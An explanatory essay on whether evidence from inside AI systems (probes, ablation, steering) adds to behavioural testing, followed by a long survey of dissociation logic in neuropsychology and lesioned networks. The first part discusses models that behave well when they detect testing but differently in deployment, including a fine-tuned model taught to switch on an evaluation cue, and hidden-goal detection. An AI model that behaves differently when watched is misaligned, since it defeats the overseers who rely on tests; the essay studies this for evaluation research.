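# When Evidence from Inside an AI System Adds to Behavioural Tests

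## What behavioural tests leave open and what internal evidence could add

Behavioural evaluation means judging an AI system by its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking at the computation behind them. Exam-style benchmarks work this way, and so does red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into doing harm. An evaluator with access to the system's workings can also examine the numbers that a neural network computes on its way to an answer, and alter them to see how the answer changes. This evidence takes more effort to collect and is harder to interpret, so it is worth collecting only where it shows something that the outputs, including those from a few more tests, do not.

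In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid string in the training data, such as `(())`, had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested properly. Every invalid string failed both conditions. A network could therefore label every string correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The two rules give different answers for a string like `)(`, which is valid by the counting rule but invalid by the nesting rule. Given 1,000 such strings, 66 networks accepted every one and 28 rejected at least nine in ten. Another 18 labelled strings only according to whether the first bracket was an opening one.

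Li and colleagues asked whether they could have predicted this from the networks' internals, using only ordinary strings. A transformer's attention heads set how much each earlier position contributes to the next step of the computation. In some networks, a head gave a different weight to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point than it gave to the rest. This pattern predicted which of the 180 networks with two or three layers would reject most of the badly nested strings. Of the networks with the pattern, 96% did so (a precision of 0.96), and 68% of the networks that did so had the pattern (a recall of 0.68).

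An evaluator could have sorted most of these networks without looking inside them, by testing a handful of well-chosen strings such as `)(`. This works only if the evaluator has already thought of the right string, and much of the dispute over internal evidence is about how often that happens.

### Reading and altering a network

As a network processes an input, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for each word position. Internal-state evidence is any finding from reading or altering a system's activations or components.

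The most common reading tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from activations, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Papers often grade probes by AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks cases. It doesn't set the score that triggers an alarm, so it can't show how many false alarms a user will face.

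A successful probe shows that information can be read from a network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene. Ablation, the counterpart of a brain lesion, switches off part of a network to see what fails. Steering adds a chosen direction (a fixed list of numbers) to the activations while the model runs, to change what it represents. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a short explainer from Oliver's Notes, gives an example in which a model's middle layers favour the right answer but its output does not. One possible explanation is that a later attention head suppresses the answer. If so, ablating that head should raise the answer's probability. If the probability doesn't change, the explanation is probably wrong.

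### Added value and its three forms

The added value of internal-state evidence is how much it improves a prediction or explanation that already uses the best available behavioural evidence. The baseline has to be this strong because almost any probe looks useful compared with a weak behavioural test.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give a way to put a number on this. Let B be the baseline evidence and A the activation. Train one probe on B alone and another on B and A together, then subtract:

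added value = performance(B and A) − performance(B)

Hewitt and colleagues used a baseline that gave each word a fixed list of numbers, the same in every sentence. For someone evaluating an AI system, the baseline would be the transcript and the test record. Training one probe on the activations alone and comparing it with another trained on the baseline can mislead badly. Hewitt and colleagues imagine an activation that records the part of speech of ambiguous words only. A probe trained on it would do worse than one trained on the baseline, since most words are unambiguous, yet the activation holds exactly the information the baseline lacks. In ELMo, an early language model, the second layer's measured contribution to identifying parts of speech rose from 0.16 to 0.20 bits when the probe was trained on the activations and the baseline together.

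Internal evidence can add to behavioural tests in three ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others. One is predicting behaviour on untested inputs. In the brackets case, the attention pattern improved the forecast even for someone who already knew how Li and colleagues had configured each network.

Internal evidence can also explain why a behaviour occurs. Among the bracket networks with the telltale pattern, by far the most common type of attention head worked against the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention weights, so that every earlier position counted equally, networks with this type of head rejected more of the badly nested strings. Only networks with a rarer type got worse, as expected if the head applies the rule. So the pattern was a good sign that a network followed the rule, but it didn't explain well how the network did so. The same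 ablation reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by just 0.6%, which shows that a part can seem idle on familiar inputs and still matter a good deal on strange ones.

Finally, internal evidence can distinguish systems that behave alike. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two image classifiers that both scored well on a standard set of photographs. They traced each decision back through the classifier to the pixels that had contributed most. For pictures of horses, one classifier relied on the horse and rider, while the other relied on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. Nobody had noticed the tag in the set of 9,963 images, which people do not look through one by one.

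Lapuschkin and colleagues then ran an ordinary behavioural test. They pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, and the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Anyone could have run that test beforehand, but nobody had a reason to. Knowing which test to run is a gain from looking inside the system, even if the test then settles the matter alone, so I don't think even a sceptic should count this case against internal evidence.

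### Why a finite set of tests cannot settle the matter

A model that does something harmful on some input outside a test suite can give the same outputs as a safe model on every input in the suite. The two models then have the same test record, so no way of scoring the record can distinguish them. Adding tests can rule out more of these harmful models, but not all of them, because the suite is still finite.

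Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem. A model there is a policy π(a | h, z), the probability of an action a after an interaction history h, given a cue z that correlates with being under test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour on a finite set of histories only.
- The possible models include some whose behaviour can depend on z.
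- Two models exist that coincide on all the tested histories and diverge on others.

The probability of any transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's moves, averaged over the cue. On tested histories, these probabilities are the same for both models. Each possible transcript is therefore as likely under one model as under the other, so no decision rule that uses transcripts alone can tell the models apart better than chance.

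The argument is short because its last assumption, that the two models exist, supplies nearly all of the conclusion. The open question is whether training produces such models. Santos-Grueiro offers a simulation and a real model. In the simulation, an agent crosses a grid containing lava. Guardrails are always present during tests but only half the time in deployment. Over 100,000 test episodes, a robust agent failed 0.009% of the time, and an agent that took shortcuts when guardrails were sparse failed 0.008% of the time. In deployment, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the shortcut-taking agent 48.4%.

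For the real model, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on roughly 1,500 examples. It learned to print a refusal label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and a compliance label when told that it was deployed. It printed the right label for every unseen prompt. But when those statements were reworded, it did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, including just one of the 1,440 meant to signal deployment. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore be used to install this kind of switch deliberately, but the experiment does not test whether training ever installs a robust one that nobody asked for.

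The same paper gives an upper limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment. If the cue carries I nats of information about whether the model is being tested, the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats. If the cue carries only 0.02 nats, the largest possible gap is 20 percentage points. Making tests closely resemble real use can therefore help behavioural testers, because it reduces the information the model could use to behave differently.

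In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how many tests it takes to find a rare failure. If a trigger appears in a fraction ε of test inputs, m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. For a trigger in one input per thousand, the first hit takes 1,000 tests on average, and a 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 3,000. Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not help in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered so randomly that every query has the same small chance of hitting one. Such failures can occur without any deceit by the system. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. The bounds concern worst cases, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

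### What access to the internals repairs

With internal access, an evaluator can observe a model's internal states as well as its outputs. Santos-Grueiro shows that two models with identical outputs then become distinguishable if their internal states differ in distribution on at least some tested histories. A model that checks whether it is being tested, and then behaves well, may have traces of that check in its internal states.

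Internal evidence fills only part of this gap. The evaluator still sees internal states on a finite set of inputs, and a mechanism that stays dormant on all of them may be present in the weights (the numbers that training fixes) without showing in the activations. Differences in activations also need interpreting, because even two harmless networks will differ internally if they start training from different random numbers. According to Srivastava, the randomly scattered trigger that defeats clever questioning would also defeat a known internal defence, because the triggering inputs form no cluster in the activations for a detector to find.

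Srivastava does prove a positive result about probes. Suppose a probe detects the hidden state with known sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and specificity (the share of clean cases it leaves alone), and let γ be their sum minus one. The share of inputs that set off the hidden state is then

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / γ

and the number of samples needed for a good estimate depends on γ, however rare the trigger was in testing. The catch is that the samples must come from deployment. Somebody who has those, and can score the outputs for harm, needs no probe to estimate the average harm: about 740 scored outputs pin it down to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Srivastava's further formula, for the harm done when the hidden state is active, holds only in special cases. With triggers in a tenth of inputs and a probe that is right nine times in ten, it turns a true harm of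 1 into 0.56. The correction for prevalence is sound, and it is the part worth keeping.

### Block's lookup machine

Long before this, philosophers had asked whether two systems could behave identically and still differ in a way that matters. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defended psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. Block was arguing against an idea descended from the Turing test, that being able to reply sensibly to any remark is enough for intelligence.

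The argument rests on an imaginary machine. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Programmers give the machine a list of all those in which one party's replies make sense. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of every reply beforehand. The same design would work for a longer test, with a longer list.

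Block anticipated the complaint that psychologism is prejudice against unfamiliar machinery. Block held that Martians who reasoned by quite different methods from ours would still be intelligent, because psychologism rules out certain kinds of processing but does not prescribe one. Block answered the suspicion that this changes the meaning of "intelligence" with the example of a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The player's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that the player is. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

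No real system could store such a list, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows 10^400 strings of 100 words. Any real system that converses well must therefore compute its replies, and how it does so remains an open question.

Block's case also differs from the safety argument, in which the safe model and its double behave differently somewhere the tests do not reach. Within the hour, Block's machine has no behaviour left to discover, so knowing about the list explains its replies but does not help predict whether they will make sense. An evaluator who cared only about harm during that hour could ignore the list. After the hour, knowing about the list does improve prediction, because it shows that the machine will have no reply to give.

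### What the text already holds

The strongest reason to doubt that internal evidence adds to behavioural tests is that an activation is a fixed function of the input and the weights, a = f(x, W), where x includes any words the model has already produced. A reader who has the text therefore lacks only what depends on W. Further tests reveal some of that too, because the model's answers depend on its weights. For example, a bracket network's answer to `)(` gives some information about W without anyone looking inside the network.

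What internal evidence can add depends on whether the question is about the text or the model. If it is about the text, such as which topic a document covers, the data processing inequality applies. This theorem implies that processing a text cannot add information about its topic that the text did not already contain. Questions about the model, such as whether it has a hidden goal, are different because models with different weights can produce the same text from different activations. The activations may then hold privileged information, which an observer with the same text but no access to that model cannot recover.

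Hewitt and colleagues argue that activations can be useful even for questions about the text. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain version, but a reader without the key can use only the plain version. Computation can make information usable without creating any. They therefore measure how much a specified family of readers, such as simple linear classifiers, can extract. By that measure, an activation adds less as the reader of the text it is compared with improves, and that reader may now be another language model. Experiments that compare probes with capable text-only observers test how much activations add in that case.

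### A worked example

In this invented example, 10% of 10,000 models hide a goal. Of the models that hide a goal, 95% pass the behavioural tests, as do 99% of the rest. A probe then examines the models that passed, and flags 90% of those with a hidden goal and, wrongly, 5% of the others.

| | All models | Passed the tests | Passed, then flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a goal | 1,000 | 950 | 855 |
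| Do not | 9,000 | 8,910 | about 446 |
| Share that hide a goal | 10% | 9.6% | 66% |

The pass hardly changes the estimate because both groups pass at nearly the same rate. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more often a piece of evidence turns up when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. It is 95/99, or 0.96, for a pass and 90/5, or 18, for a flag. If the probe does not flag the system, the probability of a hidden goal falls to about 1%.

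The result depends heavily on the error rates. If the false alarm rate were 20% instead of 5%, a flag would raise the probability to 32% instead of 66%. The rates must also hold among models that passed the behavioural tests, whose hidden goals may be harder for a probe to detect than those of models that failed. Measuring the rates requires models whose hidden goals are already known, which is one reason researchers plant such goals on purpose. Another behavioural test that caught 90% of the remaining hidden goals, with 5% false alarms, would raise the probability as much as the probe does.

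Now suppose that the probe detects only the topic of the transcript. Models with a hidden goal talk about money in 90% of their transcripts, other models do so in 5%, and the probe fires whenever money comes up. Its error rates and AUROC are the same as before. But anyone who reads the transcript can see that it is about money and reach 66% without the probe. Among transcripts on the same topic, the probe fires equally often whether or not the model hides a goal, so its likelihood ratio given the transcript is 1 and it adds nothing to what the reader already knows. Error rates alone cannot distinguish this probe from a useful one, so evaluators also need to compare it with a reader of the same transcripts.

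## Single and double dissociation: the inference and its pitfalls

Neurologists have long drawn conclusions from damaged brains, often using dissociations as evidence. In a single dissociation, damage impairs task A and spares task B. A double dissociation adds another patient, who does badly on B and normally on A. Psychologists have often inferred from a double dissociation that the two tasks depend on separate parts of the mind. Researchers who ablate parts of language models draw similar conclusions from similar patterns, so any flaws in the inference also affect their work.

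By 1825, the French physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud had the idea that two activities are functionally separate if damage can disrupt each of them alone. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber defined double dissociation in 1955. Teuber knew that damage to both temporal lobes makes it hard to tell things apart by sight, and asked whether those areas deal with sight in particular. Finding that the same patients could still tell things apart by touch would not be enough, since sight might be more vulnerable to such damage. Teuber therefore also wanted a patient with damage elsewhere who could tell things apart by sight but no longer by touch. In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Tim Shallice worked out which versions of this pattern a single system could produce.

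### Two patients and a model of memory

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) illustrates the inference with two patients whose memories failed in opposite ways. After surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of H.M.'s brain, H.M. could not commit new events to long-term memory, but could still repeat six digits in order and five in reverse. A severe head injury had damaged K.F.'s left parietal lobe. Given two digits, K.F. could recall only the first, and also did poorly with letters and words, but scored normally on a test of learning new pairs of words.

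In the 1960s most psychologists believed that information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Nancy Waugh and Donald Norman published an influential version of this model in 1965, based on memory experiments with healthy people. H.M. fits the model well, because damage can spare the short-term store but affect something else that long-term memory needs. K.F. does not fit it, because a faulty short-term store should have ruined long-term learning too. Shallice later recalled telling Elizabeth Warrington, who had described the case, that it "was theoretically impossible". They went on to publish it together, and opinion moved towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without going through the store that holds spoken digits.

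K.F. alone was enough to contradict the old model. But with only his case, someone could have argued that repeating digits is harder than learning word pairs, and that a damaged memory fails at the harder task first. H.M.'s case counted against that explanation, because he could repeat digits but could not learn word pairs.

Behavioural experiments on healthy people had seemed to settle the question in favour of a single route. Behavioural evidence from systems with parts missing then changed researchers' minds.

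### Why a single dissociation may only show that one task is harder

A single dissociation, in which someone does one task normally but another poorly, may arise because both tasks use the same system and one puts more demand on it. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, give the example of the many people who can walk normally but hardly run. Running uses the same legs, heart and lungs as walking but strains them more. Similarly, Shallice saw no reason to suppose that a patient who could read common words but not rare ones had lost a special system for rare words.

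Karl Lashley had found something like this in rats by 1930. Destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any location, seriously disrupted its ability to run a complex maze, but it could still run a simpler maze after losing half. If Lashley had tested each rat only once, after removing 30%, the results would have looked like evidence that one area of the cortex was specialised for complex mazes.

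A single dissociation can still be strong evidence against a particular theory. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives the example of phonological dyslexia, in which patients read whole words fairly well but cannot read invented ones aloud. Some network models of reading have trouble reproducing even this single dissociation. Whether a model can reproduce it has to be worked out for each model and can't be inferred from a general rule about dissociations.

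### One capacity and two curves

Difficulty can also produce what looks like a double dissociation. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) describes two hypothetical patients who differ only in how much they have left of one capacity, such as attention or working memory. The mildly injured patient has 75% of it and the severely injured one has 30%.

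On one task, the score is proportional to capacity. On the other, the score follows an S-shaped curve, which stays high through mild damage and then falls steeply. One formula with this shape is

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−(c − 50)/8))

where c is the percentage of capacity left. The scores come out as follows:

| | Capacity left | Proportional task | S-shaped task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly injured patient | 75% | 75 | 96 |
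| Severely injured patient | 30% | 30 | 8 |

The mildly injured patient does better on the S-shaped task than on the proportional one, and the severely injured patient does the opposite. Anyone who compared each patient's two scores would report a double dissociation, even though both tasks depend on the same single capacity. Shallice called such misleading results resource artefacts.

Bullinaria (2003), in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, found the same crossing of curves in a simulated network with 100 hidden units (the units between input and output). The network learned regular items, which followed a pattern, and irregular items, which did not. Half of each kind appeared 20 times as often as the rest during training. After light damage, the network did better on the frequent irregular items than on the rare regular ones, but after heavier damage the order reversed.

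Comparing the patients with each other avoids the artefact. In the table, the mildly injured patient scores higher on both tasks. If both tasks depend on a single capacity, and more of it never lowers a score, the patient with more of it must do at least as well on both. To see why, let c be the amount of the capacity a patient has, and let f(c) and g(c) be the scores on tasks A and B. If patient 1 beats patient 2 on task A, then f(c₁) > f(c₂), which is possible only if c₁ > c₂. But then g(c₁) ≥ g(c₂), so patient 2 cannot score higher on task B. A true crossover, in which each patient beats the other on one task, therefore rules out a single capacity of this kind. H.M. and K.F. show a true crossover, since H.M. repeats more digits and K.F. learns more word pairs.

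A slightly different but common definition requires each patient to score within the normal range on one task and below it on the other. Davies points out that this may not be enough. One patient might score just inside the normal range and the other just outside it, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

### When more can be worse

The proof fails if increasing a quantity can make a task harder. Suppose a brain or a network has a setting p, and its score is p on task A and 100 − p on task B. At p = 75 it scores 75 on A and 25 on B, and at p = 30 it scores 30 on A and 70 on B. The scores cross over even though only p has changed.

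Davies describes a network, built by Christopher Kello and colleagues, in which changing a single setting produced a double dissociation. They trained the network with the "gain" of its hidden units, which multiplies the input each unit receives, set to 1. When they lowered the gain, the network did better on new items than on exceptions it had learned. When they raised it, the network did better on the exceptions. Both changes harmed performance, so it makes no sense to ask which version of the network had "more capacity".

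Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter pattern called reversed association. It requires at least three conditions, such as different patients or levels of damage. Between one pair of conditions, both task scores rise. Between another pair, one score rises and the other falls. For example, scores of (20, 20), (60, 60) and (80, 40) on tasks A and B would qualify. The setting p above could never produce this pattern, because it always moves the two scores in opposite directions.

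More generally, suppose that each task's curve only ever rises or only ever falls as a single process improves. The two scores then move together throughout or in opposite directions throughout, and a reversed association is impossible. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, set out how much the conclusion depends on such assumptions:

| What the researcher assumes about the two curves | What rules out a single process |
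|---|---|
| Both go the same way | A simple crossover |
| Each goes one way, not necessarily the same | A reversed association |
| Either may rise and then fall | Neither pattern |

Kadlec and van Rooij also corrected Dunn and Kirsner's claim that only processes that vary independently can produce a reversed association. Suppose one process has strength p, which increases from zero, and the other always equals −p². If task A depends on their sum, p − p², its score rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If task B depends on −p² alone, its score falls throughout. The two scores therefore move in opposite directions at first and then fall together, which is a reversed association, even though the first process completely determines the second. So the pattern can show that two processes exist, but not that anything could damage one and leave the other intact.

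State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, puts this reasoning on a graph. Each condition is a point, with its score on one task on the horizontal axis and its score on the other on the vertical axis. If only one underlying quantity varies between conditions, the points lie on a single curve. If two vary freely, the points spread over an area. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (2019) applied the method to published studies of reasoning and category learning that researchers had cited as evidence for distinct processes. Many of the dissociations disappeared because they had depended on the assumption that test scores change in direct proportion to the underlying process.

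State-trace analysis counts the quantities that vary, and a single system can have several. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, therefore argue that the method gives no information about the number of systems, and Dunn, who has done much to promote it, agrees. The simulations in *State-trace analysis* (2014) show the problem in a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. Changing only the network's learning rate produced more than one curve. An evaluator who inferred two competing systems from those curves would have been wrong.

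### Noise, ceilings and striking cases

The discussion so far has treated scores as exact, but real scores are not. If patients' results change a lot from day to day, two patients can appear to cross over in one session and show the opposite pattern in the next. Bates and colleagues warn that unreliable tests also correlate weakly with each other, so they produce more apparent dissociations.

Ceiling effects are another problem. Healthy people score close to 100% on many clinical tests, so their scores don't show how quickly performance falls after brain damage. It may fall much faster on one test than on another with the same healthy average. Bates and colleagues therefore prefer to compare an unusual patient with a large sample of other patients, whose scores cover more of the range.

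Published cases are also the striking ones. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* argues that a rare dissociation, considered apart from the wider population of patients, proves only that such a case exists. To conclude that everyone's mind has the same division, researchers must assume that people's minds hardly differ before injury. They can then attribute the rarity to chance, arguing that few injuries damage only one component.

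Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow measured how rare such cases can be in a network trained to produce plurals and past tenses. They damaged copies of it 13,720 times, removing a random 1% of the connections each time. By their strictest definition, a network was intact on a task if it kept at least 95% of its original performance, and impaired if it kept half or less. They found 126 networks that were impaired on irregular verbs but intact on regular ones, and one with the reverse pattern. If these had been patients and a clinic had published only one case of each kind, readers would have seen a clear double dissociation, even though the original network used a single route for all verbs.

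### How the correlation changes who looks unusual

Bates and colleagues raise a problem that earlier critics had mostly overlooked. Whether a gap between two scores is surprising depends on how strongly the scores normally correlate. They imagine a police officer who must arrest either Fred or Charlie. The officer knows only that the culprit is "very unusual" and how each suspect scored on two measures. Fred scored near average on both, while Charlie's scores were both extreme.

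Suppose that Fred is 0.8 standard deviations above average on one measure and 0.8 below on the other, and that Charlie is 2 above on both. With scores x and y measured in standard deviations, and a correlation of r between them, the usual measure of distance from the centre is

d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

and 95% of people have a d² below about 6 if the scores follow a normal distribution. If the measures are unrelated, Fred's d² is 1.3 and Charlie's is 8, so Charlie is the suspect. If the correlation is 0.9, Fred's rises to 12.8 and Charlie's falls to 4.2. When two measures nearly always agree, the odd person is the one for whom they disagree.

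Bates and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using records from a rehabilitation hospital in Rome. One sample had suspected language problems, mostly after left-hemisphere strokes, and the other had suspected neglect (a failure to attend to one side of space or of one's own body), mostly after right-hemisphere strokes. By the loosest definition, a patient shows a dissociation if they score above the sample's average on one test and below it on the other. Half of all patients would meet this definition if the two tests were unrelated.

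| Pair of tests | Patients | Correlation | Dissociated | Expected given the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects, naming actions | 157 | 0.84 | 20 (13%) | 18% |
| Visual illusion, crossing out lines | 146 | 0.60 | 39 (27%) | 30% |
| Understanding sentences, repeating them | 130 | 0.35 | 46 (35%) | 39% |
| Visual illusion, neglect of own body | 145 | 0.21 | 62 (43%) | 43% |

The last column comes from a standard formula for normally distributed scores, arccos(r)/π, which predicts the counts quite well without any information about anyone's brain. The counts under this definition therefore mostly reflect the correlation between the tests.

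The counts also run contrary to what theorists would have expected. Researchers have long debated whether brain damage can affect nouns and verbs separately, which is what the naming tests measure. The illusion and the line test both test for the same kind of neglect, and hardly anyone cares whether patients dissociate on them. Yet the share of patients who dissociated was twice as large on the neglect tests as on the naming tests. A much stricter definition requires one score at least a standard deviation above average and the other at least a standard deviation below. By that definition, none of the 157 patients dissociated between naming objects and naming actions, whereas nine or ten would have done so if the two tests were unrelated.

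Allowing for the correlation between scores on the two naming tests changes which patients count as showing a dissociation. Bates and colleagues drew an ellipse that should contain half of the scores, and 85 of the 157 patients fell outside it. Most of these patients were above average on both tests or below average on both, and only 14 were above average on one and below on the other. Bates and colleagues don't call either count the right one, but suggest choosing the definition that best matches outside evidence, such as the location of each patient's lesion or their scores on other tests of the same ability.

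### From a dissociation to separate components

Even a reliable crossover does not show which components the two tasks don't share. Chater asks the reader to imagine that human bodies are invisible, and that scientists can study them only by watching javelins and shots fly. Both events use nearly the whole body, but the two grips press on different patches of skin. An athlete with blisters from too much javelin practice can therefore still put the shot, and one with blisters from the shot can still throw the javelin. The scientists might wrongly conclude from this pattern that the body has separate systems for javelin and shot-put.

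The same goes for allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another the reverse, yet nobody digests the two foods in separate systems. In both of Chater's examples, the dissociation points to a real difference. The mistake is to infer that the difference is large, because a very small one can produce an equally sharp dissociation.

A crossover can arise even when two tasks normally use the same parts. Chater gives the example of a right-handed person who stands both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. After an injury to the right hand, the person can pick fruit with the left hand but cannot write. After an injury to the legs, the person can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. The tasks differ only in which part can be replaced.

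Chater and Ganis tested the inference on a machine they fully understood, a memory circuit from a digital computer. While its control signal is on, the circuit repeats each input as it arrives. When the signal goes off, the circuit holds its last output and ignores new inputs. They cut each wire and damaged each part in turn. Of the resulting lesions, 5 abolished only the repeating, 9 only the holding, and 16 both.

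The circuit consists of seven simple logic gates. The closest it comes to a modular structure is a front half that lets the input through or blocks it and a back half that stores the result. Someone who trusted the inference would have ruled out this description, because both halves work in both tasks. Without having seen the circuit, they might reasonably but wrongly propose one module for repeating, another for holding and a switch to choose between them, and explain the damage that abolished both tasks as damage to the switch.

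The capacity curves do not help with this circuit either, because they treat damage as the loss of some quantity. A damaged gate may get stuck at 0, get stuck at 1 or copy one of its inputs, and these faults can affect the two tasks quite differently even when they are equally severe.

### What happens in damaged networks

A brain is unlike a seven-gate circuit, and the inference might be more reliable in networks that learn. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 16 hidden units on all 256 possible strings of eight binary digits. The network had to copy 224 of the strings unchanged. The other 32 began with four identical digits, and for these it had to flip the last three digits. It used the same units and connections for both groups.

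Cutting one connection produced errors on half of the exceptions and 0.4% of the ordinary strings. Cutting another produced errors on 41.5% of the ordinary strings and none of the exceptions. Together, the two cuts show a true crossover within one small network that nobody had divided into modules. Reducing all the weights at once produced errors on 96.9% of the exceptions and none of the ordinary strings.

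Bullinaria and Chater did not think this result discredited double dissociations. Their network was so small that a few connections mattered a great deal, even though they had no identifiable function. Bullinaria reports that in later work the double dissociations faded as the networks grew and each connection mattered less. Only a single dissociation remained, in which the rule outlasted the exceptions as damage increased. The network learns regular items sooner because the weight changes they require reinforce one another, so by the end of training those items can withstand more damage. Ablation in a large network is therefore less likely to produce a double dissociation by accident, unless the researcher searches many lesions or picks parts that happen to be unusually important.

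Larger networks can still show a double dissociation if the damage falls in different places. David Plaut trained a network to get from the spelling of a word to its meaning. One set of connections produced a first estimate of the meaning and another refined it. Removing 20% of the first set mainly harmed abstract words, such as "truth". Removing 70% of the second set harmed concrete words more. The network used both sets for every word, but concrete words have richer meanings, so refinement helped them more. The network had no module for concrete words, but the dissociation did reflect a real difference in what the two sets of connections did.

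### Inference to the best explanation

By the late 1990s, psychologists were publishing papers with titles such as "Why double dissociations don't mean much". Davies thinks the critics refuted a rule that hardly anyone had held, namely that a double dissociation logically implies separate modules. A single counterexample refutes that rule, but scientific evidence almost never logically implies a theory. Teuber did once write of "conclusive proof", but Lawrence Weiskrantz had pointed out by 1968 that the argument falls short of logical proof, and later called it "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

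On Davies's account, a double dissociation supports separate modules if they explain it better than the alternatives do. The counterexamples still matter because they add alternatives. When the only choice was between a diagram with one module and a diagram with two, the two-module diagram was almost automatically the better explanation. Now that working networks can produce the pattern in other ways, separate modules have to explain it better than those networks do.

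As with any evidence, how strongly a double dissociation favours two routes over one depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is with two routes divided by how probable it is with one. From Plunkett and Bandelow's lesions, Davies estimates that about 1.3 in a million randomly chosen pairs of damaged copies of a single-route network would show a double dissociation. To tell whether this low figure favours two routes, someone would have to damage a two-route network in the same way and see whether it gives the pattern more often. Even if it does, other evidence might favour a single route strongly enough to outweigh the result.

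Researchers have disagreed about whether a double dissociation in reading aloud requires two separate routes. Some patients can read regular words and invented ones like "slint", but pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". Others can read regular and irregular words but not invented ones. Max Coltheart and colleagues explained this with one route that looks up whole words and another that converts letters to sounds by rule. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland trained a single network on 2,897 words, and it pronounced more than 97% of them correctly, including irregular ones. It was worse than people at invented words, but a later network matched healthy adults on those too. A single route could therefore be enough for an undamaged reader to pronounce all three kinds of word.

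The patients were harder to explain. To account for both disorders, Seidenberg, Plaut and their colleagues used a larger model with two routes, one directly from spelling to sound and the other through meaning. They still disagree with Coltheart about what the routes do, because their direct route also reads exception words. But the evidence from patients moved both sides towards two routes, which healthy readers' scores had not done. A double dissociation seems able to achieve about that much, which is far less than showing how the mind is organised.

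One part of the dispute shows why networks are easier to study than patients. Some people with damaged knowledge of word meanings still read exception words correctly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that these people relied less on meaning before they fell ill. Coltheart calls this circular, because nobody tested those patients beforehand. A researcher who ablates a network can keep an undamaged copy and check how much it relied on the ablated part.

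### What the site of the damage adds

Psychologists often infer separate modules from patients' scores alone. Teuber's definition required different lesion sites, but the later psychological version dropped this requirement. Coltheart went further and held that no fact about brain activity could confirm or refute a theory of how the mind processes information, because such a theory describes functions and doesn't predict where in the brain they happen.

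Davies replies that a two-module theory does not predict a double dissociation either, unless one assumes that an injury can damage one module without the other. Psychologists who study patients already make that assumption, so they cannot object on principle to evidence about location. To show how location can serve as evidence, Davies imagines a brain with only two places, left and right, and compares two theories about a pair of tasks. If a single system spread over the whole brain does both tasks, the chance that two patients show a double dissociation is, say, 1 in 1,000 wherever their lesions are.

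If there are two systems, both may be spread over the whole brain, and the chance of a double dissociation is then again 1 in 1,000. Alternatively, each may have its own place. Two patients then have a 1 in 10 chance of showing a double dissociation if their lesions are in different places, and no chance if they are in the same place. Davies treats all these possibilities as equally likely.

| What the researcher knows | Chance with one system | Chance with two systems | Likelihood ratio |
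|---|---|---|---|
| The scores show a double dissociation | 0.001 | 0.0255 | 25.5 |
| The same, and the lesions are in different places | 0.001 | 0.0505 | 50.5 |

Most of the evidence here comes from the scores, and knowing the location doubles its strength. This added value, in the sense of the previous section, depends on both patients' brains having the same layout. If the two systems are as likely to have swapped places between patients as not, location adds nothing and the ratio returns to 25.5. A common layout is a safe assumption for human brains, but two networks trained from different random starting points may well differ in layout, so a researcher who compares their lesions has to establish which parts correspond.

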